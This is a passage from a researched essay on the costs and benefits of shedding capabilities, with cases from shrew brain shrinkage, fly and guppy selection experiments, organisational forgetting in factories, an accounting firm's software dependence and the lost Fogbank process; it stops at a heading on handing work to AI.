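The common shrew, *Sorex araneus*, weighs about 7 grams in winter, has one of the highest metabolic rates per gram of any mammal and has to eat every few hours. It neither hibernates nor migrates. Young shrews are born in early summer, reach full size within weeks and begin to shrink in late summer. The spine shortens, the braincase flattens, and the liver, spleen and brain lose mass, until the shrew reaches its smallest size in February. In spring it grows again, breeds and dies, usually at about 13 months. The Polish zoologist August Dehnel described the cycle in 1949, and biologists call it Dehnel's phenomenon.

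Thomas, Richter and colleagues (2025) report in *Seasonal and comparative evidence of adaptive gene expression in mammalian brain size* that a shrew can lose up to 26% of its brain mass. Lázaro, Nováková and colleagues (2021), in *Geographic patterns in seasonal changes of body mass, skull, and brain size*, combined measurements from several populations and found that, on average, brain mass fell by 21% and then rose by 10%. Because the rise starts from a smaller brain, the average adult ends up with a brain about 13% lighter than that of a shrew in its first summer.

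Scans of living shrews show a much smaller change. Baldoni, Raptis and colleagues (2025), in *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change*, used magnetic resonance imaging on shrews from southern Germany. Brain volume averaged 224 microlitres in summer and 207 in wild winter shrews, a fall of 7.5%. They suggest that earlier estimates were higher because they were based on external skull measurements, and that warmer winters may have weakened the effect. The skull explanation is incomplete at best, because Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues, in *Cognitive skills of common shrews (Sorex araneus) vary with seasonal changes*, weighed fresh brains from the same area a few years earlier and found a fall of 21.4%, almost three times as large.

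Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues (2018) sliced one hemisphere from each of 30 common shrews, ten for each stage of the seasonal cycle, to find out which brain regions change (*Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew*).

| Part of the brain | Summer to winter | Winter to spring and summer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hemisphere | −16.1% | +9.8% |
| Hypothalamus | −31.6% | +47.8% |
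| Thalamus | −27.9% | +27.5% |
| Neocortex | −27.7% | no clear change |
| Striatum | −18.2% | no clear change |
| Hippocampus | −9.5% | +8.4% |
| Cerebellum | no clear change | no clear change |

The neocortex, which handles much of a mammal's perception and spatial reasoning, makes up about a fifth of the hemisphere in summer but accounts for more than a third of the winter loss. It doesn't clearly grow back before the shrew dies, whereas the hypothalamus, which regulates appetite and energy use, recovers completely.

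Some of the changes follow the demand for particular skills. Male shrews roam much further in spring to look for mates, and one part of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, grew back by 18% in males but not in females. Black-capped chickadees, which hide food and later find it, have a hippocampus 17% smaller outside the storing season. Energy use predicts the pattern less well. Lázaro and colleagues reasoned that if shrews shrank their brains purely to save energy, regions that use little energy, such as the thalamus, should shrink least. But the thalamus lost more than a quarter of its volume.

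Later scans show a different regional pattern. *Programmed seasonal brain shrinkage in the common shrew via water loss* (Baldoni, Reisert and colleagues, 2025) reports a total loss of 21 cubic millimetres, or about 9%. The pons and medulla, parts of the brainstem, lost 4.9 cubic millimetres and the neocortex only 1.5. If the neocortex takes up the same share of the brain as it did in the sliced hemispheres, it shrank by about 3%, compared with 28% in the slices. Sliced brains from north-eastern Poland showed almost the same pattern as the German ones, so the disagreement is probably due to the methods rather than the populations. For now, the claim that shrews sacrifice their neocortex in particular depends on measurements of sliced tissue.

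### How the shrew keeps regrowth cheap

Whether a temporary loss is worthwhile depends partly on how hard it is to rebuild what was lost, and the shrew seems to make rebuilding easier by keeping its brain cells. In their study of water loss, Baldoni and colleagues counted cells in summer and winter brains and found no fall in the number of neurons. The proportion of water inside the cells fell, while the proportion between them rose, so the brain seems to shrink largely because its cells do. But these changes in water can't explain all of the shrinkage, since their size didn't predict how much a brain shrank.

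A shrew that keeps its neurons when its brain shrinks mainly has to enlarge them again. An animal that let its neurons die would have to grow new ones, connect them correctly, and perhaps relearn whatever the old connections stored. This suggests that the shrew's regrowth takes little energy, but nobody has measured how much.

Gene activity gives some hints about how the cells survive. Thomas and colleagues measured gene activity in the hypothalamus at five points in the cycle and found that 210 genes differed between autumn and spring. One of them, *BCL2L1*, produces a protein that helps stop cells from killing themselves, and it was more active in autumn, when the brain is shrinking. But when the researchers added extra copies of the gene's messenger RNA to ferret brain cells and then heated them, the cells survived no better. The groups of related genes that stood out in the seasonal comparison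 were also no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Thomas and colleagues also compared the shrew with 15 other mammals and found 222 genes that are unusually active in the shrew's hypothalamus. *VEGFA*, which affects how easily substances pass from the blood into the brain, is about four times as active as in the other species. The researchers suggest that this helps the shrew's brain sense how much energy the body has. ScienceAlert reports that the same group later sequenced the shrew's whole genome and found many genes for DNA repair and for regulating water. If these genes do what the researchers suspect, shrinking safely is itself a capability that the lineage had to evolve and that most mammals lack.

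### What winter shrews can still learn

The evidence that winter shrews think less well is weaker than the evidence that their brains shrink. Lázaro and colleagues put 23 shrews in an arena with 100 wells in the sand, four of which held a mealworm pupa. Two glow sticks served as a landmark, and the shrews entered from varying sides over ten trials. Winter shrews took longer routes to the food than summer juveniles or spring adults did. The least shrew, a related species whose brain stays the same size, shows no seasonal pattern in spatial learning.

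The difference between seasons was only just significant, with seven or eight animals in each group, and differences in search time were less clear. The shrews were also newly caught and in an unfamiliar place, so stress could have affected their routes. Because each season's shrews were different individuals, the experiment can't show whether a shrew still remembers in spring what it learned in summer.

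In a second experiment, the shrews had to learn which of two smells in a Y-shaped maze led to a mealworm. Summer shrews chose correctly in 64% of trials and wild winter shrews in 63%, with heavily overlapping margins of error. Baldoni and colleagues nevertheless describe the summer shrews as the better performers. A shrew's brain volume didn't predict its success. The test may have measured motivation as much as learning, since the summer shrews' estimated success rate rose to 89% by the sixth trial and then fell to 24% in the last.

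Shrews may also need less spatial memory in winter, when their territories are smaller. If so, a somewhat worse memory would matter less in the season when the energy to maintain a better one is hardest to find.

### Cold, food and the timing of the loss

A winter shrew uses as much oxygen per gram as a summer shrew, even when the air is 30°C colder, so any energy it saves comes from having a smaller body. Wild shrews lose about a fifth of their body mass and therefore need roughly a fifth less energy. The smaller brain must account for only a small part of this saving. If the brain used a tenth of the shrew's energy, and its consumption fell in proportion to its size, shrinking it by 7.5% to 21% would save only about 1 to 2% of the total. The saving could be even smaller if the brain loses mostly water. A saving of that size could matter to an animal that starves within hours, but Lázaro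 and colleagues note that no direct evidence yet links the shrinkage to survival.

Hunger doesn't trigger the seasonal shrinkage. In *Seasonal reversible size changes in the braincase and mass of common shrews*, Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues (2019) kept three groups of shrews in natural daylight with unlimited food and tracked their braincase height with X-rays.

| Group | Summer to winter | Winter to second summer |
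|---|---|---|
| Wild | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| Captive, natural temperatures | −11.8% | +7.9% |
| Captive, constant 18°C | −9.6% | −3.3% |
| Captured in winter, natural temperatures | | +0.4% |

Even the shrews in the warm room shrank, although they had plenty of food and no cold to survive. Temperature seems to matter more for regrowth, which didn't happen at a constant 18°C. But the shrews captured in winter didn't regrow their braincases at natural temperatures either, and nobody knows why.

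Because winter returns every year, selection can produce an animal that behaves as if it foresaw it. The shrew begins to shrink while food is still plentiful. The weakness of this arrangement is that the shrew follows a schedule that suited its ancestors, even in the warm room, where an agent that could assess its own situation would have had little reason to shrink.

Comparing two mole species helps to separate the effects of cold from those of scarce resources. In *Winter conditions, not resource availability alone, may drive reversible seasonal skull size*, Nováková, Lázaro and colleagues (2022) measured 202 skulls of European moles, which face cold winters, and 104 of Iberian moles, for which the hardest season is the hot, dry summer. The European moles' braincases became 11% lower by November, relative to the length of their tooth rows, and regained 4% by the following July. If scarcity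 alone caused shrinkage, the Iberian moles' skulls should have shrunk in summer, but they stayed the same size all year.

The contrast is between only two species, so it could have other causes, such as the different timing of their breeding seasons, and skull height is only an indirect measure of brain size. But other evidence also points to winter climate. Shrews' braincases shrink more towards the north-east of Europe, where winters are harsher, although measurements of brain mass show no such trend. In *Profound seasonal shrinking and regrowth of the ossified braincase*, Dechmann, LaPoint and colleagues (2017) found a change of similar size in the common weasel, a carnivore only distantly related to shrews. Like shrews, weasels have a fast metabolism and stay active all winter.

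Food probably still matters over many generations. *Fifty years of data show the effects of climate* (Taylor, Muturi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the seasonal change in shrew skulls from Poland's Białowieża Forest became larger between 1955 and 1985. The climate warmed and the soil dried over that period, which makes earthworms, the shrews' main food, harder to find. A larger change in a warming climate fits poorly with the suggestion that warmer winters explain the small changes in the German scans.

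### Sea squirts, barnacles and ants

Bostrom's sea squirt, which settles on a rock and digests part of its brain, is a weaker example of giving up cognition than it seems, because the animal rearranges its cognition more than it gives it up. In 2011, Takeo Horie and colleagues labelled cells in the larva's nervous system with fluorescent proteins and followed them through metamorphosis. Most of the larva's neurons disappeared, along with the nerve cord in its tail, but some survived, and supporting cells from the larva's nervous system produced new neurons for the adult. According to Nautilus, the adult's brain is larger than the one it replaces. The animal gives up what it needed for swimming and choosing a place to settle, and builds a nervous system for life attached to a rock.

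The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* gives up its brain permanently. After a female larva uses her brain to find a crab, she injects a mass of cells into the crab and leaves the rest of her body behind, including the brain. She will never search for a host again, so keeping the brain has no option value, and it doesn't matter how hard it would be to rebuild.

The brain of the Indian jumping ant, *Harpegnathos saltator*, can shrink and regrow. When a colony loses its queen, workers fight a long series of duels, and the winners begin to lay eggs, stop hunting and stay in the nest. In 2021, Clint Penick and colleagues reported that these reproductive workers have brains 19% smaller than foragers' brains. The researchers then made some of them revert to ordinary workers, and within six to eight weeks their brains had returned to forager size.

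The saving probably helps to produce eggs, so the ant exchanges some cognition for reproduction. Unlike a shrew, which can rely on spring to arrive at about the same time each year, an ant can't predict whether it will lose its position. Being able to rebuild its brain in a few weeks protects it if it does. If the shrinkage were permanent, a worker that won the duels and later lost its position would be a poor hunter for the rest of its life.

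### Flies bred to learn

Seasonal changes affect the whole body, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of cognition. Breeding experiments avoid this problem by selecting for cognition directly. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, then at the University of Fribourg, offered fruit flies two surfaces for laying eggs, one flavoured with orange and one with pineapple, and made one of them bitter with quinine. A few hours later they offered both again without the quinine. They bred the next generation from eggs laid this second time on the flavour that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which flavour to avoid had more offspring.

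From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies were clearly better at this than unselected ones. They learned faster and remembered for longer, even with flavours that were new to them. A change this quick must have come from genetic variation the original flies already carried. Selection in the flies' earlier environment hadn't made those variants common, which suggests better learning either helped little there or did some harm.

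Mery and Kawecki found that when food was short, larvae from the fast-learning lines competed less well than larvae from unselected lines. In 2008, Kawecki and other colleagues reported that fast-learning flies also had 15% shorter lives. They also found that flies selected for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young. Because selecting for either trait reduced the other, the trade-off is unlikely to be due to chance.

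These harms come from having the ability, since larvae from the fast-learning lines did worse even though the contest involved no training for them to remember. Under the expensive brain hypothesis, the cause would be the brain's energy use, but Nautilus reports that genes linked to learning also seem to affect bodily processes linked to lifespan. If the harm is a side effect of particular genes, an agent that could improve its learning in some other way might avoid it.

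A different experiment found that using the ability can be harmful. In 2005, Mery and Kawecki trained some flies in sessions with breaks between them, which produces long-term memory and requires the fly to make new proteins. They trained others in sessions in quick succession, which produces a less stable kind of memory. Without food and water, the flies that had formed long-term memories died sooner, while the less stable memory had no detectable effect. Since the groups differed in their training and not in their breeding, the harm came from forming the memory.

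An animal can avoid the harm of using an ability by not using it. Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat found in 2013 that starving fruit flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events. When the researchers switched the relevant neurons back on during training, the flies formed the memories again but died sooner. Free disposal roughly holds here, because a fly can keep the ability and not use it when energy is short. It fails for the larvae of the fast-learning lines, which can't avoid the effects of their genes.

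### Guppies bred for larger brains

The best-known selection experiment on brain size itself used guppies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers began with three populations of 75 breeding pairs. They had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first and then decided which offspring to keep. From each population they bred one line from parents with large brains for their body length and another from parents with small ones. Relative brain size differed by 9% after two generations and by up to 14% after three, while body size stayed the same.

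Large-brained females were better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart for a food reward, and large-brained males learned more quickly to find a female in a maze. In their first report on these lines, in 2013, the researchers also found that large-brained males had guts about 20% smaller than small-brained males did. In females the difference was about 8%. Large-brained pairs produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood than small-brained pairs.

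This supports a trade-off between the brain and other organs more directly than comparisons between species can, because the researchers chose which fish would breed and repeated the experiment in three populations. But the trade-off didn't extend to everything that takes energy. Kotrschal and colleagues tested whether large-brained males had less conspicuous sexual traits, as expected if those traits compete with the brain for energy, or more conspicuous ones, as expected if a better brain helps males find food. The large-brained males were more colourful and had longer tails and genitals, with no difference in testis size or sperm number. In single-sex groups they were also in better condition. However, the fish had plenty of food, which may have hidden trade-offs that would appear in a poor season.

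A later experiment put the fish in large artificial streams with predatory pike cichlids. Large-brained females survived 13.5% better than small-brained ones, while brain size made no clear difference to males' survival. A female with 19% fewer offspring per brood would need to survive about 23% better to leave as many offspring, since $1/0.81 \approx 1.23$. This comparison is rough because it applies a difference in first broods in the laboratory to a whole life among predators. But it illustrates how the best brain size could depend on how dangerous the stream is, and why it might differ between the sexes.

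### Fast learners in the wild

Learning quickly doesn't always help an animal outside the laboratory. Lisa Evans, Karen Smith and Nigel Raine tested how fast 85 bumblebees learned to associate a colour with food, then recorded their foraging in the field for the rest of their lives. Fast and slow learners collected food at similar rates, but slow learners kept foraging for more days. Fast learners may have stopped sooner because of the upkeep of a better brain, the effort of learning or a greater willingness to take risks, so the study doesn't show whether having better cognition or using it shortened their foraging lives.

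The measured benefit of fast learning for bees also depends on where they forage and on what researchers compare. In an earlier study, Raine and Lars Chittka compared whole colonies and found that the slowest-learning colonies brought in 40% less nectar than the fastest. Fast learning may help most when the best flowers change often, and little when a bee can return to the same patch every day.

Psychologists at the University of Exeter found clearer evidence in pheasants that using a cognitive ability can be harmful. They taught chicks which of two options gave a reward, then swapped the options and measured how quickly each chick unlearned the first rule. After release, the chicks that had been quick to switch were less likely to survive. People put out feeders where the birds lived, so a bird could do well by staying at one feeder. The researchers' best explanation is that flexible birds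 tried more places, covered more ground and met more predators.

If so, the quick birds died because their ability led them to explore when staying put would have been safer, not because their brains needed too much energy. A quick learner could learn to stay at its feeder, but a single encounter with a fox can kill it before it does. The ability to switch is sure to be harmless only if the agent can tell when switching is a mistake. The evidence is a correlation, though, and birds that switch quickly may also be bolder, which could be dangerous in itself.

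Other field studies found the opposite. Nautilus mentions mouse lemurs whose cognitive performance predicts their survival, fast-learning fish that breed more successfully, and birds whose larger brains help them live in cities. The field studies show that, within a species' ordinary range of ability, more cognition can either help or harm, which would be hard to explain if cognition were always worth having. They don't show that animals usually do better with less of it.

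### Brains evolved in a computer

In a simulation, researchers can replay evolution with and without selection, which is almost impossible with living animals. The computer scientist Larry Yaeger built Polyworld, a simulated flat landscape in which agents see, move, eat, fight and mate. Each agent has a neural network whose wiring depends on its genes. Everything an agent does uses energy, including running its network. The program sets no goal for the agents, but those that find food and mates leave more offspring.

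Yaeger, Virgil Griffith and Olaf Sporns measured the complexity of these networks, which is high when different parts of a network do different things but still influence one another. To find out how much of any increase was due to selection, they ran each simulation twice. In the second run, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the first, but the computer picked at random which individuals reproduced and which died. Any trend in that run had to come from random genetic change.

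At first, complexity rose faster in the runs with selection than in the random runs. It then levelled off with selection but kept drifting upwards in the random runs, where it eventually became higher. Yaeger and colleagues concluded that selection favours more complex networks until the agents behave well enough for their world, and after that mainly keeps the networks as they are. Most further changes to a network that already works would make it worse.

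These agents forgo extra complexity but don't lose what they have, so Polyworld is evidence about when agents stop pursuing capability, not about when they give it up. Complexity is also only a rough measure of cognition, since a simple network may solve a problem that a complex one can't. What counts as "well enough" depends on the food supply, energy use and dangers that Yaeger chose for the simulated world. If rivals or the environment kept getting harder to deal with, the same agents might have reason to keep becoming more complex for much longer.

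## Firms: production records and case studies of lost skills

Managers, unlike natural selection, can plan the loss of a skill. They can compare a specialist's salary with a consultant's fee, or write down how a department does its job before closing it. But much of what a firm can do depends on what its employees know, and employees forget, retire and have aims of their own. A firm can therefore lose a skill without anyone deciding to give it up.

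### Learning or asking

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a theory of how much each person in a firm should know. Workers run into both common and rare problems, and they can ask a manager about the ones they can't solve. Learning takes time and money, but asking uses the manager's time. A worker should therefore learn to solve a problem only if it comes up often enough that learning takes fewer resources than asking each time.

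Suppose an employer spends €200 a year to keep a technician trained to repair one type of fault, and each question to a manager about the fault takes up €30 of the manager's time. The training is worthwhile if the fault occurs at least seven times a year. If a phone line cuts the cost of a question to €15, the threshold rises to 14, and the training is no longer worthwhile for a technician who sees the fault ten times a year. This is the shedding rule's comparison of $c$ with $pb$, where the benefit $b$ is the avoided cost of asking.

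Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a simplified version of the model. Arrange all possible problems from the most to the least common on a scale from 0 to 1, and let each worker learn those up to $z$. Let $a$ be the cost of learning the whole range, $h$ the share of a manager's time that it takes to answer all of one worker's problems, and $M$ the cost of a manager, including pay and training. If $F(z)$ is the share of problems that the worker can solve alone, the firm wants to minimise

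$$C(z) = az + h\,(1-F(z))\,M.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = h f(z) M$, where $f(z)$ is how often the problem at $z$ comes up. The last problem worth learning is the one that costs as much to learn as to ask about.

For example, suppose the frequency falls linearly to zero along the scale, so that $F(z) = 1-(1-z)^2$, and a manager costs twice what a worker produces ($M = 2$).

| | $a$ | $h$ | Range learned | Problems solved alone | Workers per manager | Cost per worker |
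|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% | 75% | 20 | 0.30 |
| Asking gets cheaper | 0.4 | 0.125 | 20% | 36% | 12.5 | 0.24 |
| Learning gets cheaper for workers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% | 94% | 80 | 0.18 |

Initially, a worker who learned everything would cost the firm 0.40, the same as one who learned nothing. When asking gets cheaper, the firm's best choice is a worker who knows less than half as much as the previous best choice, and the firm's costs fall by a fifth.

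The firm can still solve every problem, because the model assumes that managers know everything their workers do and more. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, conclude that people with little skill acquire less knowledge in an organisation than they would working alone, because they can ask others for directions. The highly skilled acquire more, because a large team uses what they know. So the theory predicts that individuals will give up or forgo knowledge while the firm keeps it. But it covers only a single period and leaves out what happens when the person others rely on for answers resigns.

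### Does cheaper communication reduce what workers decide?

Bloom and colleagues illustrate the model with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors in distant countries once had to decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Now that asking is easy, they make few major decisions. Nurses, by contrast, have gained responsibility because technology gives them the information to diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor.

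Bloom and colleagues tested the idea more widely, using a sample of about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They combined 2006 interviews with plant managers with data on the software their firms used. The managers reported how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also reported whether production workers set their own pace and divided up tasks themselves.

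Two kinds of software make information easier to obtain. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) helps plant managers by putting a company's data on orders, stock, production and finance into one system, and computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps production workers. Intranets instead make it easier to ask someone else. As the model predicts, plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP, by about 0.19 standard deviations, and less in firms with intranets, by almost the same amount. Workers with CAD/CAM made more of their own decisions, and their plant managers supervised more people. Workers in firms with intranets made fewer decisions, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

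Firms that trust their plant managers may be more likely to buy ERP, so Bloom and colleagues estimated its effect using firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had more autonomy. This estimate is much larger than the one from the simple comparison and very imprecise, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

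Two rival explanations fit less well. If these technologies affected autonomy by helping parts of a firm coordinate, intranets should have increased it too. If they did so by automating routine tasks, computer-aided manufacturing should have left workers with fewer decisions. The model is about how knowledge is distributed, but the survey measured only who makes decisions. An ambassador with a telephone may know as much as earlier ambassadors did but have less chance to use that knowledge. The study is therefore good evidence that easier communication moves decisions upwards, but only indirect evidence that the people below lose knowledge.

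### Do firms forget how to build things?

Production records come closer to measuring what a firm can do. In aircraft factories and shipyards, the labour needed for each unit usually falls as the firm builds more of them. Economists describe this with a stock of experience $E$, which grows with output $q$ and may also decay:

$$E_{t+1} = \delta E_t + q_t, \qquad L_t = A\,E_t^{-\beta}.$$

$L$ is the labour needed per unit, $\beta$ measures how quickly experience reduces it, and $A$ is a constant. If $\delta$ is 1, the firm forgets nothing.

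In 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard estimated $\delta$ for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose production rose, fell and rose again. He found that the company lost about 39% of its experience each year, or about 4% a month. At that rate, a factory with steady output never has more than about 2.6 years' worth of experience. If it halves its output, its experience eventually halves too. If each doubling of experience cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%, each aircraft would then take 25% more labour than before.

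In an earlier paper, published in 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated a far higher rate of loss at the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard lost about a quarter of its experience each month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% of its experience left after a year.

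Later research has cast doubt on both estimates. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used records from the US National Archives to account for changes in the kinds of ship the yards built. He found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) had already linked the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more equipment per worker and to lower quality, which made the ships more likely to develop dangerous fractures. Changes in equipment or quality can therefore be mistaken for learning or forgetting.

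Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski replied to Benkard on aircraft production. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, which made the MD-80 airliner, and knew what went wrong on the assembly line when output changed. Sometimes parts ran short, or airlines with grounded aircraft asked the factory to take replacement parts from unfinished planes. A model that included these shortages, along with strikes, closely matched the MD-80's costs without any organisational forgetting. The three economists had no direct data on shortages for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure, which reduced the apparent role of forgetting.

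They also looked at costs around strikes. Production workers were away and could get out of practice, while managers and supervisors did their jobs. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. This suggests that a firm can recover quickly from a short interruption if the people who organise production stay. The strikes are weaker evidence about a slump that lasts for years, in which managers leave too.

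A firm can lose experience because staff leave or because the skills of those who stay decline. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these two causes in ambulance companies. They found that the companies lost experience, and that declining skills accounted for a sizeable part of the loss. The evidence as a whole suggests that firms lose some experience, at rates that vary between industries and are probably well below the early estimates for shipyards.

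This evidence doesn't establish that firms gave up skills because keeping them wasn't worthwhile. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental from intentional forgetting, and a slump in production falls somewhere between the two. Managers who cut output don't aim to lose skills, but they may expect to. If practice is the only way to keep a skill, the cost of keeping it includes any loss on aircraft the firm builds just to stay in practice. A firm that expects orders to recover soon may be right to accept that loss, and a firm that doesn't should let the skill go. The production records show how costs changed, but not whether anyone weighed the cost of keeping a skill against its future value.

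### An accounting firm and its software

Researchers can use case studies to follow the decisions themselves. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) describes a firm with nearly 1,000 employees, under the pseudonym AccComp, that does accounting for other companies. One of its tasks was to record how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. The tax rules for this differ from the accounting rules, so the gap between the two sets of figures can grow over years, and mistakes are hard to trace afterwards.

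In 2008 AccComp bought software that did nearly all of this work. Accountants entered what each item had cost and how its value should fall, and the program did the calculations and produced a finished tax report. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. Errors that had often led to questions from the tax office almost vanished. AccComp's managers were partly aware of the risk to their staff's expertise, so they made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to the others. The program could also show the reasoning behind its calculations.

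The accountants rarely looked at these explanations. They lost interest in the internal training, stopped following changes in the law and sent reports to the tax office without checking them. One experienced accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". AccComp encouraged outside training but didn't require it, and it never tested the accountants' knowledge because nobody saw a reason to while the software worked.

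In 2015, senior managers replaced several systems with one company-wide system. It had no special functions for this task, and the managers didn't realise how much the accountants relied on the old software. The accountant responsible for the rules disagreed with the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had entered the differences between the accounting and tax figures, which the old software had done automatically. Some of the accountants hadn't known these entries were needed. AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the figures.

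The accountants then relearned the task by studying the law and the old program's manual, and by working backwards from its spreadsheets to find out how it had made its calculations. AccComp ran workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and AccComp later automated some of the repetitive steps again.

This account rests on 25 interviews with 16 people at AccComp, the software company and a professional association. The researchers arrived after the software was gone and couldn't measure anyone's skill before or after, so they relied on what people remembered. Some of the distress may have come from the extra manual work. The missing entries are better evidence of lost knowledge than the distress is, because extra work alone doesn't explain why accountants were unaware of a step.

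Nobody collected the figures needed to judge whether AccComp should have maintained the skill, but the shedding rule gives a rough estimate. If each accountant had needed five days of practice a year to stay competent, and the software was expected to last seven years, then, ignoring discounting, letting the skill go would have been better only if relearning it, including the damage from errors, amounted to less than 35 working days per accountant. Since the recovery was still under way about two years after the change, practice would probably have been the better choice. The threshold would rise to 50 days if the software lasted ten years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that AccComp had used the software for over a decade.

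In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the manager of the accounting team still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. He may be right about the software. Practising the task by hand a few days a year would have left most of the time savings intact.

AccComp's clearest mistake was not knowing what it could no longer do. The managers who withdrew the software assumed that their accountants could manage without it. Had they known otherwise, they could have retrained people first or kept the software. The shedding rule assumes that an agent knows which capabilities it has, but an unused skill fades without warning, and the people who make the decisions in a firm often lack the skill themselves.

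Some of the loss happened without anyone forgetting. Two of the accountants joined around the time the software arrived and never learned the harder parts of the task. They had forgone the skill, but the firm still shed it, because its new employees didn't replace what the experienced ones were losing. A firm could lose a skill completely in this way even if none of its employees forgot anything.

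### A material nobody could make

Some lost skills go unnoticed for decades. In the 1980s, American nuclear laboratories produced a classified material codenamed Fogbank for the W76, a submarine-launched missile warhead, and then stopped. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes government auditors, who found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the expert staff had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead, planned for September 2007, was a year late, and the agency spent $69 million on the production problems.

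The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that this doesn't prove the laboratories had lost their technical expertise. It says the same audit describes bad management, because the agency knew that producing Fogbank was one of the programme's main risks and failed to manage that risk. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole $69 million to forgetting. But the agency faced the risk only because it had lost the process, so both explanations can be true.

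Even so, the loss may have been worth it. If production had stopped 20 years earlier, $69 million would be about $3.5 million per idle year. Keeping a specialised plant and its staff ready could easily have cost more than that, although the full cost of rebuilding also includes new facilities and a year's delay to the programme. Keeping thorough records, a form of mothballing, would have cost much less than either maintaining the plant or rebuilding the capability.

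However, records would not have solved everything. A 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The workers of the 1980s didn't know that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have recorded this. When their successors used purer ingredients, the product came out wrong. An agent that plans to rebuild a capability from its own notes may therefore underestimate the time and resources it will need, especially if it learned the capability by trial and error.

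### Who gains when workers lose skills

A firm that simplifies its employees' jobs may become more productive while they become less skilled. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American sociologist Harry Braverman argued that work under capitalism generally tends this way. In his account, managers take over the planning and leave workers with simple tasks, which lowers wages and gives managers more control. Kowalik's *Embracing automation from deskilling to upskilling* summarises Braverman's view that workers on automated lines have less influence over their work, so their skills matter less and they feel disconnected from the results.

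Braverman drew on the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage's observation that dividing a job by skill can lower its labor cost. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which only two need a craftsman. A craftsman paid $30 an hour would cost $300 for the whole job. If the employer pays someone else $15 an hour for the simple part, the job costs $180. The firm produces the same output, so it has lost no capability, but it needs only a fifth as much of the craftsman's time, and most of its workers never learn the whole job.

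The history of American manufacturing supports part of this. In the nineteenth century, factories that divided up the work replaced many artisans who had made whole products, and often employed women and children to operate the machines. In a 2014 study of census data, Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo found that artisans' share of manufacturing jobs fell between 1850 and 1910 while machine operatives' share grew.

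The same data also support the main reply to Braverman. The share of office workers, managers and professionals grew as well, so manufacturing lost jobs in the middle of the skill range and gained them at both ends. In the economy as a whole, skilled work became more common. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in 1998 that the early factories had replaced skilled labour, but that electricity and continuous production raised demand for it in the early twentieth century. James Bessen questioned whether the new factory jobs were unskilled, since weavers at the power looms of Lowell, Massachusetts, needed many months of practice to reach full speed.

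Deskilling therefore happened to particular crafts, and Braverman was wrong to extend it to work in general. Bloom and colleagues found that computer-aided manufacturing was associated with more autonomy for production workers, which also counts against a general tendency toward deskilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review other studies of business software, which had mixed results. Some found that auditors who relied on decision aids knew less, one found no deskilling from enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, and another found that employees lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system.

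At AccComp, the interests of workers and managers were almost the opposite of those in Braverman's account. The accountants were glad to be rid of a tedious task, and when the software was removed, they pleaded for its functions to be added to the new system. The managers at first resisted because they wanted the accountants to have the knowledge themselves. But the accountants had also taken a risk, because they remained legally responsible for reports they no longer understood. In extreme cases, an accountant can go to prison for misreporting. Rinta-Kahila adds that deskilling gives the software's supplier more bargaining power over the firm.

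Not all of these losses benefited the people whose skills declined. A craftsman whose employer divides the job loses his skill without having decided that it is no longer worth having. The accountants who skipped their training came closer to deciding this, but they assumed the software would stay.

### Handing work to AI

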